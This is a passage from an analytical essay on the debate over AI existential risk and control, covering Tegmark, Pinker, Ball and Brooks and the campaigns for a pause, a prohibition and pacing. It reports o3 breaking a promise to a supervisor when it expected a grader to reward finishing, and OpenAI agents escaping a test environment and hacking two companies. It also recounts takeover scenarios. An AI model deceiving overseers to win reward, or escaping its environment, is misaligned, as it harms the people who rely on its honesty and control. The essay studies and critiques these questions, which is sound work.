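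Tegmark told the senators that the most advanced systems are opaque and that researchers, including himself, had much work to do before they could reliably understand and predict even the models of 2023.

Pinker doubts that ignorance of this kind leads to catastrophe. In the usual story, someone asks an AI to make paper clips and it turns everything, including people, into paper clips. Pinker calls such stories self-refuting. They require designers brilliant enough to create an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and a machine clever enough to transmute elements but too stupid to understand a request. He argues that working out what a speaker means is part of being intelligent. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) still calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the paper clips.

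He is right about the stupid genie, since today's LLMs are good at working out what people mean by an ordinary request. But a system can understand exactly what its makers want and still do something else, just as an employee can understand the expenses policy and cheat on it. Its makers need not have been fools, because the system may have passed their tests.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for this gap in OpenAI's o3 model. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what the developers want will behave identically to one that does whatever the grader rewards. The researchers therefore made what the grader rewards differ from what the developers want.

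Researchers took versions of o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

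A version from late in the run broke the promise 87 percent of the time when its documents stated that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 percent when they stated that it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late version recalled that the leadership counts any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader runs tests on the code, and broke the promise anyway.

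The pattern also appeared in choices of no moral importance, such as using single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set those other authorities against one another. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models they had trained to please one authority, and it usually identified the right one. It did worse with the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

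This is good evidence that training can produce a model whose honesty depends on which answers it predicts will score well. It also weakens Pinker's case for relying on testing, since a model that behaves well because it predicts a grade would still pass the tests. But the evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and a company would normally add safety training before releasing a model. The invented documents may also have changed more about the model than the intended beliefs.

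None of these models tried to gain power. Their eagerness for a good grade even helped people control them, because the late version became far more honest when told that the grader rewards honesty. That works as long as somebody can judge the answers and the model expects them to. It would be much less reassuring for a superintelligence, whose work people might be unable to judge. The study also shows that researchers can detect a hidden motive by experiment, so Tegmark's fourth premise is too strong if it means that nobody can verify anything about a system's goals. Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether their method will keep working, since a more capable model might notice the planted beliefs.

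### The off switch

If a machine has the wrong goal, people might still be able to turn it off. Pinker points out that when the computer HAL becomes dangerous in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, an astronaut disables it with a screwdriver. He adds that a power-hungry AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation, because it would need people to build its processors and supply its electricity.

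When The World asked Tegmark whether people could pull the plug on a superintelligence, he said no and compared it to a heat-seeking missile fired at your plane. The comparison is poor because the missile belongs to an enemy and is already in the air, whereas a company's AI runs in a building whose power the company can cut.

There are better replies to the objection that people could switch the machine off. Wiener pointed out that somebody has to know when to press the switch. A machine that has learned to please its graders may give no sign that it should be switched off. Copies of it may also be running elsewhere, and people may depend on it so heavily that switching it off would also shut down hospitals and banks.

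The forecast *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by a group that included Alexander, tells a story along these lines. Pinker (2026) begins *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with the forecast's worst ending, in which the AI bides its time until its makers think they have solved the problem of its goals. It cures most diseases, ends poverty, covers the prairies with factories, and kills nearly everyone in 2030 because people have become an obstacle. Pinker finds this not credible. It is only a story, but two of his earlier objections don't apply to it, because the AI understands its makers perfectly and people are glad to let it out of the vat.

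Pinker's faith in institutions is a more serious answer. He argues that prophets of technological doom forget that laws and customs also shape what a technology does. He points out that rich democracies have long been able to put a monitored camera in every bedroom but have not done so. Societies do correct many of their mistakes this way, but only if they survive the mistake and have time to respond, and both are in doubt with superintelligence.

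Tegmark sometimes makes the opposite error and treats control as impossible. His Senate statement divides AI into narrow systems, controllable general-purpose systems and uncontrollable ones. It equates the last group with superintelligence, which "by definition" people cannot effectively control. This definition assumes the conclusion. A machine that far exceeds human ability might still do as it is told, and the premises about goals are meant to settle whether it would. In a Guardian interview excerpted by MIT News, Tegmark himself described a hopeful future in which people build superintelligence responsibly, control it and benefit from it. His claim that nobody yet knows how to do this is more defensible.

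Pinker considers a malevolent, all-powerful and tamper-proof computer a fantasy, and his advice is "Don't build one." Tegmark, who campaigns for a prohibition, would agree with the advice, but he thinks companies are trying to build something close to such a computer.

### Horses, ants and data centres

In recent interviews, Tegmark has put the argument in biological terms that build on his book. He explained in Ask Biologist's *Life 3.0* that bacteria are Life 1.0 because they learn nothing during their lives. People are Life 2.0 because they can learn new skills, as he did with English. Life 3.0 could redesign its body as well as its mind.

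In October 2026 he called superintelligent AI a new species, defining a species, in essence, as anything that can preserve its complexity and copy itself. He expects robots smarter and stronger than people could clear land, build factories and produce more robots, according to InternetUA. He also mentioned the AI agents in the recent Hugging Face incident, which had cooperated, quarrelled and suspected one another of cheating.

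A definition of a species as anything that preserves and copies itself is too loose to prove much. A computer worm does both, and nobody expects worms to take control from humans. The argument depends on whether the machines would be much more capable than people and have goals of their own, and calling them a species adds no evidence for either premise.

Tegmark said that people keep horses because they find them useful or like them, but destroy ants that get in the way. He imagined robots that decide to cover California with data centres and want to demolish the houses there. The residents resist, and the robots treat their own violence as self-defence. This could happen without the robots hating anyone, as long as they wanted the land and people no longer had a say.

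The analogy with horses is imperfect because horses did not design people, whereas people will design the first of these machines and can try to make them care about human beings. Tegmark responds by asking how people would control billions of machines that think faster than humans do and share what they learn almost instantly. He complains that those who say humans will always be in charge never explain this. The question is fair, but the lack of an answer today doesn't show that no answer exists.

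People kept far fewer horses once cars and tractors could do their work, so the comparison with horses is less comforting than it first seems. Even if machines did keep people on, well fed but with no influence over their own future, that would still be an existential catastrophe. Tegmark made a similar point to The World when he spoke of his two-year-old son. He said he wants the boy to have a meaningful future, and that surviving would not be enough if machines had made him obsolete.

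## Pause, prohibition and pacing: what the campaigns ask for

People who accept Tegmark's argument about control still have to decide what governments and companies should do. Campaigners have made three different demands since 2023. A pause would stop development for a set time, a prohibition would ban it until stated conditions hold, and pacing would deliberately slow it without stopping it.

| | Pause (2023 letter) | Prohibition (2025 statement) | Pacing (a waiting period proposed for law, 2026) |
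|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence | Using a new frontier model to improve the next one |
| When it starts | At once | At once | Whenever a company finishes training such a model |
| How long it lasts | At least six months | No set limit | 60 to 90 days |
| What ends it | The calendar | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | The calendar |

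A deadline can pass with the danger unchanged, while a condition may never come true.

### Six months without a stronger model

In the Future of Life Institute's letter, dated 22 March 2023, the signers asked laboratories to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, publicly and verifiably. If the companies did not act quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to work out shared safety rules. The letter's main principle had no time limit: developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable.

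Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) reported that more than 1,800 people had signed the letter by 31 March and that four AI experts were unhappy that it cited their work. The letter had over 50,000 signatures within two months, but the laboratories carried on training. The one-sentence extinction statement followed in May, and the heads of the leading laboratories could easily sign it because it contained no specific demands. Fortune (2023) called the sentence "threadbare" and shared Acemoglu's complaint about distraction from nearer harms.

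Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asks what anyone would have done with the extra months. He argues that the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about research on the models, but the signers also wanted time to write rules. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies wrote that the world still lacked the tools to slow AI down deliberately, and people could have spent six months in 2023 building some of those tools.

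For the course paper *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked people why they had signed the pause letter. They contacted the first hundred signers with public email addresses and nearly every early signer connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, and spoke to 21 signers in person. Only "a few" shared the letter's focus on existential risk (the paper gives no exact number), and almost nobody had signed with much hope of a six-month pause.

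Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter but valued it as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI is too important to leave to the free market. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought it gave companies some cover for being cautious. Others wanted to alert regulators or the public. They worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, concentrated power and people's attachment to chatbots. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, was one of the few whose greatest fear was extinction, and he argued that even a 1 percent chance of it would be reason enough not to build powerful AI. All of them thought development was moving too fast.

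About a quarter of the people the students contacted took part, many of them had MIT connections, and the students admitted to "unabashed sampling bias". Their results therefore can't be used to estimate what share of the pause letter's 50,000 signatories feared extinction, but they do show that signing the letter is poor evidence of that fear. People whose main worry was something else could still take extinction seriously. MIT's Phillip Isola told the students on 8 May that he was most worried about countries turning AI into weapons, and by the end of the month he had signed the extinction statement.

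### A ban with two conditions

The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* replaced the time limit with conditions. Its signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement was launched in October 2025, though the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), now carries the date 27 March 2026. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, wrote in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026) that he had signed the statement in 2025.

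The signers range from Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most prominent AI researchers, to the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry and Acemoglu. Stuart Russell, who also signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But nobody can currently show that a superintelligence would be safe, so for now the proposal would work as a ban.

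At the same time, the institute published a national poll of Americans, whose results could help its campaign. According to Hardin, who paraphrases the questions, 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development, 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Tegmark summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have subtracted the 5 percent from 100. But the remaining 95 percent would include people who had no opinion or who wanted some regulation of AI in general, and neither amounts to opposing a race to superintelligence. The 64 percent figure is a much closer measure of that opposition, and it is still a clear majority.

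Tegmark also wanted the 2025 statement to separate two groups within the AI safety community, both of which had signed the extinction statement. People in what he calls Camp A think superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country should build it first and safely. People in Camp B think nobody should race, because the result would be uncontrollable or would lead to tyranny, disempowerment or extinction. Tegmark says he personally invited the chief executive of every American frontier AI company to sign the 2025 statement and that none did. An employee of one leading company told Tegmark that he would have signed if not for the effect on his career. Tegmark now invites such people to promise to sign if a certain number of their colleagues do too.

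He associates Camp A with voluntary commitments and Camp B with binding safety standards like those for medicines. That division looked clearer in 2025 than in 2026, when the head of one of the companies racing to develop AI began asking for laws.

### Slowing without stopping

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Sam Altman, until then a leading advocate of faster AI, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week after the disclosure, employees of frontier AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which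 AI systems increasingly do AI research themselves.

The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), Zvi counted 1,224 signers and thought this restraint helped explain the number. People could sign without believing it was time to act or endorsing any particular account of the danger. Fortune (2026) reported that the employees went to the government partly because a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. They wanted rules that applied to everyone and a way to check compliance.

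Amodei went further in September. He wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors had greatly accelerated progress since about the summer, and that companies must slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. In the first of his plan's three parts, companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to at once. In the second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with his assessment, while President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according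 to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026).

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company benefits if everyone slows down together, whatever its motives. Amodei's evaluators would help outsiders catch a broken promise, but he describes their job as checking and reporting, which is much less than the power to stop a training run.

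At the end of November, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period before a company could use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the period would last 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled by Anthropic's voluntary promise of 14-day waits. He had already compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe thing to do is stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he revised the 50 to 85. He assumed for argument's sake that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to a critical level. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, far short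 of the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. Six waits of the length Amodei wants in law would add roughly 12 to 18 months, which might come near it. Both totals are upper limits, since researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

Amodei and Häggström also disagree about what the time gained by slowing down is for. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from AI depends heavily on how people build and govern it, rather than being fixed. If he is right, every additional month of safety research helps, but if nobody finds a way to control superintelligence, slowing down only postpones the loss of control.

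In 2026 Tegmark held that companies' promises are no substitute for law. In February he praised Anthropic and OpenAI for opposing fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, but added in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026) that people's safety "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy". In September his institute called for pressure on companies to immediately limit AI's role in improving AI.

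On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, he signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety led the effort, and more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

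Pinker signed too, although he considers most of Tegmark's doom scenarios preposterous. So did Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos, as *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) noted. They could all sign because the text doesn't demand a pause, a prohibition or pacing. Tegmark saw the text as a direct attack on the Camp A argument. Amodei defends that argument by saying that authoritarian powers may end up with AI if careful companies refuse to build it, whereas a careful company that succeeds can push its competitors to take safety seriously. His critics see him as another competitor speeding up the race. Anthropic's record could support either view, because nobody knows how fast or how carefully its rivals would have moved without it.

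### Whether a ban could work

In late 2025, Tegmark debated the prohibition with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Liron Shapira hosted the debate, and a transcript appears in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*.

Ball doubted that anyone could ever meet the conditions, because nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for specific facts, such as whether the turbines meet a technical standard, not for proof that its plane will never crash. Tegmark answered that he wanted numbers, not certainty. Before building a nuclear reactor, he said, a company must calculate that the reactor would melt down less than once in 10,000 years. A drug company measures a drug's benefits and side effects, and independent experts decide whether it is worth selling.

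This deals with the objection about proof, but it doesn't give anyone a way to do the calculation. Engineers know how pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable figures for a superintelligence. Tegmark conceded that no company could yet make the case, and said waiting 20 years to do it properly would be fine. The statement also doesn't include a test for "broad" consensus or "strong" support, so people who want to build superintelligence may reasonably fear that its opponents would never be satisfied.

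Ball also argued that researchers have to build at least large parts of superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. A ban would therefore either stop the research needed to lift it or reserve that research for an approved group, perhaps a global cartel of governments. Tegmark's closest reply was that society already restricts research on dangerous viruses to special laboratories that need prior approval. A similar rule for AI would let the research continue, but it would also create the privileged group that Ball feared. However, a ban would not stop all the relevant research, since researchers can learn something from much weaker models, as they did from o3.

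The debate's sharpest exchange was over what a law against superintelligence would ban. Ball imagined a system that had largely solved mathematics, reasoned about law and wrote code better than any person, and sped up AI research, all without threatening anyone. He expected something like it by about 2030 and feared that the law would ban it. The campaign's wording supports his worry. The institute's announcement defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the definition quoted in the introduction to the debate requires "essentially all". A system that beat everyone at two-thirds of tasks and failed at the rest would be illegal under the first definition but not the second.

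Tegmark replied that a law needn't define superintelligence. Legislators would list the harms they refuse to accept, such as helping terrorists to make bioweapons or overthrowing the government, and each company would have to show that its system was unlikely to cause them. Stronger systems would face stricter tests, just as opioids face stricter tests than cough medicine. He gave the example of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. Nobody would have thought to ban "medicines that cause babies to be born without arms or legs", but general safety trials could have caught the problem. He wrongly said that the drug had maimed more than 100,000 American babies. Most of its roughly 10,000 victims were born elsewhere because the American regulator had refused to approve it, which supports his argument better than his own version does.

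But Ball noticed that Tegmark was now defending a licensing system and not the ban in the statement. He predicted that a regulator with power over such a general technology would soon face pressure to block useful products that threatened established jobs and businesses. He would not worry much about a law that had the Supreme Court vote on whether each new model might take over the world, but a panel of interest groups voting on whether a model was good for the economy would alarm him. Tegmark agreed that such decisions could become very political and offered to start with one light requirement, that companies make a good quantitative case that their system won't overthrow the American government.

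Tegmark also said the statement was deliberately vague. He argued that campaigners first build agreement that something should be illegal, and experts then work out the definitions, as they did with child pornography. This is a reasonable account of how laws often begin, but it is less reassuring when supporters want different things, because they might write very different laws. Tegmark said that Mike Mullen, a retired admiral, signed because he worried about losing control, while some religious leaders feared for human dignity and people from Bannon to Bernie Sanders disliked the idea of workers living on handouts.

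The other standard objection is that rivals might not stop. Ball doubted that governments would agree on a ban and thought that slowing down while others did not would hurt the United States. Axios described the laboratories' version of this problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Tegmark replied that there are two races with China. One is for economic, technological and military dominance, and a country can win it with powerful tools that people control. The other is to release a superintelligence that nobody can control, which he called a suicide race. He expects the Chinese Communist Party to forbid this because the party likes control. As evidence, he repeated Musk's story of warning Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence, not the party, would run China.

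If Tegmark is right about control, the prisoner's dilemma disappears, because no country would benefit from winning the race. Browne reasons the same way when he writes that no state has an interest in AI that nobody can control. He wants Britain to ban its development at home first and then build a coalition. But governments would have to believe in the danger, and a second-hand anecdote about officials looking glum is weak evidence that China's government does. A country that expected to control its superintelligence would still have good reason to race, and to suspect others of racing in secret.

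Shapira thought the real disagreement was about the probability of disaster. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people in the next ten years, without further regulation, at "0.01% or something like that". He later said he had made the figure up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 percent if companies could legally launch superintelligence. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Ball's allows for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence, while Tegmark's assumes that companies are free to launch it and includes losses of control that everybody survives. Tegmark also cited his own group's calculation that one leading method of control would fail 92 percent of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. That calculation doesn't show how often other methods would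 fail.

Ball has changed his mind about AI risks before. In 2024 he opposed a Californian bill on catastrophic cyberattacks and bioweapons. He supported a narrower bill the following year, after OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons through problems in steps, and he could see how such a model might help someone make a virus. He told Tegmark that he had seen no comparably concrete account of how AI would cause extinction, and that he doubted any leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. But the agents that hacked other companies in 2026 escaped during a test, so neither a company's caution about releases nor a regulator's approval before sale would have stopped them. A rule for such cases would have to apply before testing begins, as a reactor licence applies before construction.

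## Rodney Brooks's seven errors in predicting AI

Rodney Brooks thinks the fears behind these campaigns come from predictable mistakes about technology. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) described seven such mistakes and used them to criticise four predictions. The first is that there will be AGI, by which he means an independent agent that operates much as living beings do. The second is the Singularity, when AI becomes better than people at AI research and improves itself beyond anything they can foresee. The third is that capable machines will not share human values, and the fourth is that machines will come to hate people and destroy them.

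Brooks thinks AGI is possible. He wrote that he would never have gone into the field otherwise, and he told a reader that people are machines made of biomolecules. He therefore accepts most of Tegmark's first premise, that intelligence does not depend on biology. But he thinks that AGI is much further away than most commentators say and that people may not be clever enough to build it.

His seven errors affect different parts of Tegmark's argument about control:

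| Error | What the forecaster does | Effect on the control argument |
|---|---|---|
| Over- and underestimating | Expects too much soon and too little later | Timing only |
| Imagining magic | Gives an unknown technology unlimited powers | Undercuts versions that need such powers |
| Performance and competence | Sees a machine do one task and assumes it has a person's wider abilities | Mostly timing |
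| Suitcase words | Reads the full human meaning into words such as "learn" | Mostly timing |
| Exponentials | Assumes that rapid growth will continue | Timing, including how much warning people get |
| Hollywood scenarios | Puts one new machine into an otherwise unchanged world | Undercuts it directly |
| Speed of deployment | Assumes that new systems spread at once | Timing, and how easily machines could gain physical power |

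### "Relax" and the reply

Brooks had made a shorter case three years earlier, in an essay that Robohub republished as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He told readers to relax, because nobody would develop malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. A malevolent machine would have to intend to harm people and deeply understand how they behave. He thought the Roomba, his former company's vacuum cleaner, perhaps had more volition than any other robot. It comes out on schedule, avoids stairs, and circles wherever its sensors detect dirt. But it does not know that houses exist, and it treats a person like any other obstacle.

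The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on making advanced AI safe, replied in 2015. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* criticizes Brooks for hardly engaging with the ideas of Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had set off the debate. Bostrom feared a machine that was extremely good at planning and indifferent to people, not one that hated them. MIRI gave the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because its faulty software, which had no malice or understanding of money, made millions of trades.

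This is a good answer to the claim that dangerous machines must be malevolent. MIRI also pointed out that Brooks was inconsistent about dates. He had cited a study of 95 forecasts of human-level AI, which found no difference between experts' forecasts and other people's, and concluded that everyone was guessing. He then wrote that we would be "spectacularly lucky" to have AI with the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years. Kaj Sotala, one of the study's two authors, replied that if nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, nobody should be confident that it is far off. MIRI compared Brooks to someone in 1850 who had seen many attempts at flight fail. That person had good reason to doubt that aeroplanes would come soon, but not to be sure that they were centuries away.

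MIRI's other argument was that a long wait for AGI would not help if making it safe took even longer, for example if AGI were 200 years away and safe AGI 250 years away. The arithmetic is correct, but it does not show that people could do much useful work on controlling a machine two centuries before it is built.

By 2017 Brooks had distinguished machines that are indifferent to people from machines that hate them, so MIRI's complaint applies less to the later essay. He still dismissed the paper-clip story. Much like Pinker, he argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society would understand the problems it was causing. When a reader objected, Brooks replied that a machine could trick people into giving up what they need only if it knew what they wanted. The reader conceded this but said the machine would still have no reason to care, and the exchange ended there.

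Brooks also rejected the hope of proving mathematically that an AI system shares human goals, pointing out that large teams working for years cannot prove a 1,000-line program safe from hackers. He thereby concedes much of Tegmark's fourth premise, that nobody can reliably verify such a system's goals. He took comfort from horses, which have their own desires and superhuman strength, and which people have used for thousands of years without mathematical proof of how they will behave. But people manage horses because they can outthink them, an advantage they would not have over a superintelligence.

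### Why technology takes longer than people expect

The futurist Roy Amara observed that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Brooks illustrates this with GPS, whose satellites the American military began launching in 1978 to help it place bombs precisely. The programme was nearly cancelled again and again, and the military did not generally accept its usefulness until the early 2000s. GPS now guides aircraft, helps to synchronise the electricity grid, and shows Brooks which side of the street he ran along.

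Amara's law bears only on when the danger arrives, and its claim that people underestimate a technology's long-run effects supports Tegmark. Brooks himself thinks this is probably true of AI. His GPS example also shows how hard it can become to switch off a technology. He wrote that if GPS disappeared, we would be "cold, hungry, and quite possibly dead".

Brooks's example of a misleading exponential is the iPod. The storage on a $400 model doubled every year between 2003 and 2007, from 10 gigabytes to 160. When raising money for his laboratory, Brooks used to show sponsors these figures and ask what people would do with all that memory in a few years. Ten more doublings would have produced an iPod with about 160,000 gigabytes in 2017, but the best one on sale that year had 128, because customers stopped demanding more once an iPod could hold their whole music collection. Exponential growth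 can also stop at a physical limit, or people can see it where it does not exist. Brooks thinks people make this last mistake about AI. He regards the success of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, as an isolated event that took thirty years to prepare, and he knows of no law governing how often such events occur.

If Brooks is right, Irving Good's idea of machines that improve themselves faster and faster loses much of its support. That would give people more time, but the control argument does not depend on speed. The iPod may also be a poor guide to the demand for intelligence. Listeners only need space for the music they own, but a company can usually find more uses for engineering when it gets cheaper.

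In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* (Brooks, 2026), published in November, Brooks grants that neural networks and reinforcement learning have had "tremendous success after success". He compares them to steam power, which transformed the world repeatedly for about two hundred years and then proved to be the wrong technology for cars and aeroplanes. The comparison is not very reassuring, since steam had changed almost everything by then. He asks how far the current methods can go and answers, "We do not know", which is much more modest than his "centuries" of 2014.

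Of the seven errors, Brooks knows the one about deployment best from his own work. Most factories, including new ones, run on programmable logic controllers, which engineers introduced in 1968 to replace electrical relays and still program as if they were relays. Consultants typically spend weeks finding out what is in a factory before tradespeople rewire it to change how it works. One large manufacturer of this equipment told Brooks that it aims for three software upgrades every twenty years. He calls the paper-clip story a "nutty fantasy" because people would still be handling the wiring for decades.

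This objection implies that one route to physical power is much harder, as well as that the danger would come later. Other routes run through software, which costs almost nothing to copy. The OpenAI agents that hacked other companies in July 2026 did not have to rewire anything, and a machine with money could pay people to do its rewiring. The evidence on robots still favours Brooks. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, observes that virtually all the visible progress in AI is in work done inside a computer, while physical AI is mostly confined to test facilities and demonstration videos. The robots Tegmark describes, which clear land and build more robots, are therefore much further from existing technology than software that escapes its makers' control.

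### Performance and competence

Brooks distinguishes performance, which is doing one task well, from competence, which is the wider understanding that a person who did the task would have. If a stranger tells you that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, you assume he could also tell you what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far people can throw one, and whether it is edible. In 2017, a program could produce the same caption but could not answer any of those questions. Brooks told Scientific American, in remarks excerpted by MIT News, that a machine's good performance at one thing "fools us" into crediting it with general human competence. This habit is hard to drop because it works well when we judge other people.

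Brooks had earlier used chess as an example in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015). Dozens of laptop chess programs had higher rankings than any human had ever achieved, but none could explain why a kind of move is good, teach a beginner except by playing against him, or know that it was playing a game. *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* extended the criticism to LLMs, comparing them to a fast talker who convinces people that there is more to him than there is. Today's chatbots can answer all of the Frisbee questions, so he now has to rely on harder tests to make his point.

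If people are making this mistake about current models, superintelligence is further away than it seems from those models. This doesn't affect the control argument, which is about a machine that really would have the competence. The mistake can also make people too trusting. Someone who sees a chatbot behave honestly in a few conversations may assume that it has an honest person's general commitment to the truth. But a version of OpenAI's o3 kept its promises when it expected the grader to reward honesty and broke them most of the time when it expected otherwise. Its honesty was performance in Brooks's sense, so his distinction is grounds for worry about machines as well as reassurance.

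Words with many meanings, which Minsky called suitcase words, encourage the mistake. Learning to use chopsticks, learning a tune and learning the way around a city are very different experiences. When people hear that a machine has "learned" something, they tend to imagine a person picking up a new subject. But machine learning in 2017 required researchers to prepare the data and design a learning structure for each new problem. Brooks listed 21 other verbs that researchers had applied to machines in a similarly limited sense, including "understand", "intend" and "reason".

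He also pointed out that the program AlphaGo, which beat a Go champion in 2016, could not cope with a small change in the rules, while a good human player could. A reader replied that its successor AlphaZero, given only the rules, had reached a superhuman level at chess, Go and shogi within 24 hours of training on each, and asked why a small rule change should matter. Brooks answered that today's systems do not learn anything like a human does. That may be true, but it concerns how the program learns and does not address the reader's point about what it can do.

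Brooks did not list suitcase words among the errors that most undermine the fear of misaligned values, and he was right not to. Anyone who dislikes saying that a machine "wants" something can describe the outcomes it tends to bring about. MIRI imagined a person trapped on a giant chessboard where a robotic knight, steered by the chess computer Deep Blue, could crush him. He would care how well the computer steered the knight, whether or not it was "really" playing chess.

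### What Newton could have known about a phone

Brooks asks us to imagine showing Isaac Newton an iPhone in the chapel of his old college. The phone glows, plays church music, and displays Newton's own annotated copy of the *Principia*. Newton could not explain how it works, so he could not know its limits. He might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold, since it makes light without fire. He might also assume it would work forever, as a prism does, because he would not know it needed charging.

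Brooks thinks people argue about superintelligence in the same way. When he doubts that it would be dangerous, they tell him he does not understand how powerful it will be. He answers that this "is not an argument", and he is right. If people answer every objection by saying that a superintelligence would find a way around it, no observation could count against the claim that it would be dangerous.

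But a claim that is impossible to refute may still be true. Newton's ignorance would also have led him to expect too little of the phone, since he would hardly have guessed that it could let him talk to someone on another continent. He could still have soundly concluded that whoever made it knew things he did not and could probably do things he could not prevent. The control argument needs only a modest conclusion of this kind. It requires a machine that is better than people at the things that matter for keeping control, and such a machine could have many limits.

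It therefore helps to ask what power an AI would need for a particular story to come true. The claim that it could talk any guard into letting it out is close to magic, because it comes with no limit or mechanism. The claim that it could find holes in our security faster than we can close them is about two speeds that engineers can measure with existing systems. Tegmark and his co-authors made both kinds of claim in 2014, when they imagined machines outwitting financial markets and developing weapons that nobody could understand.

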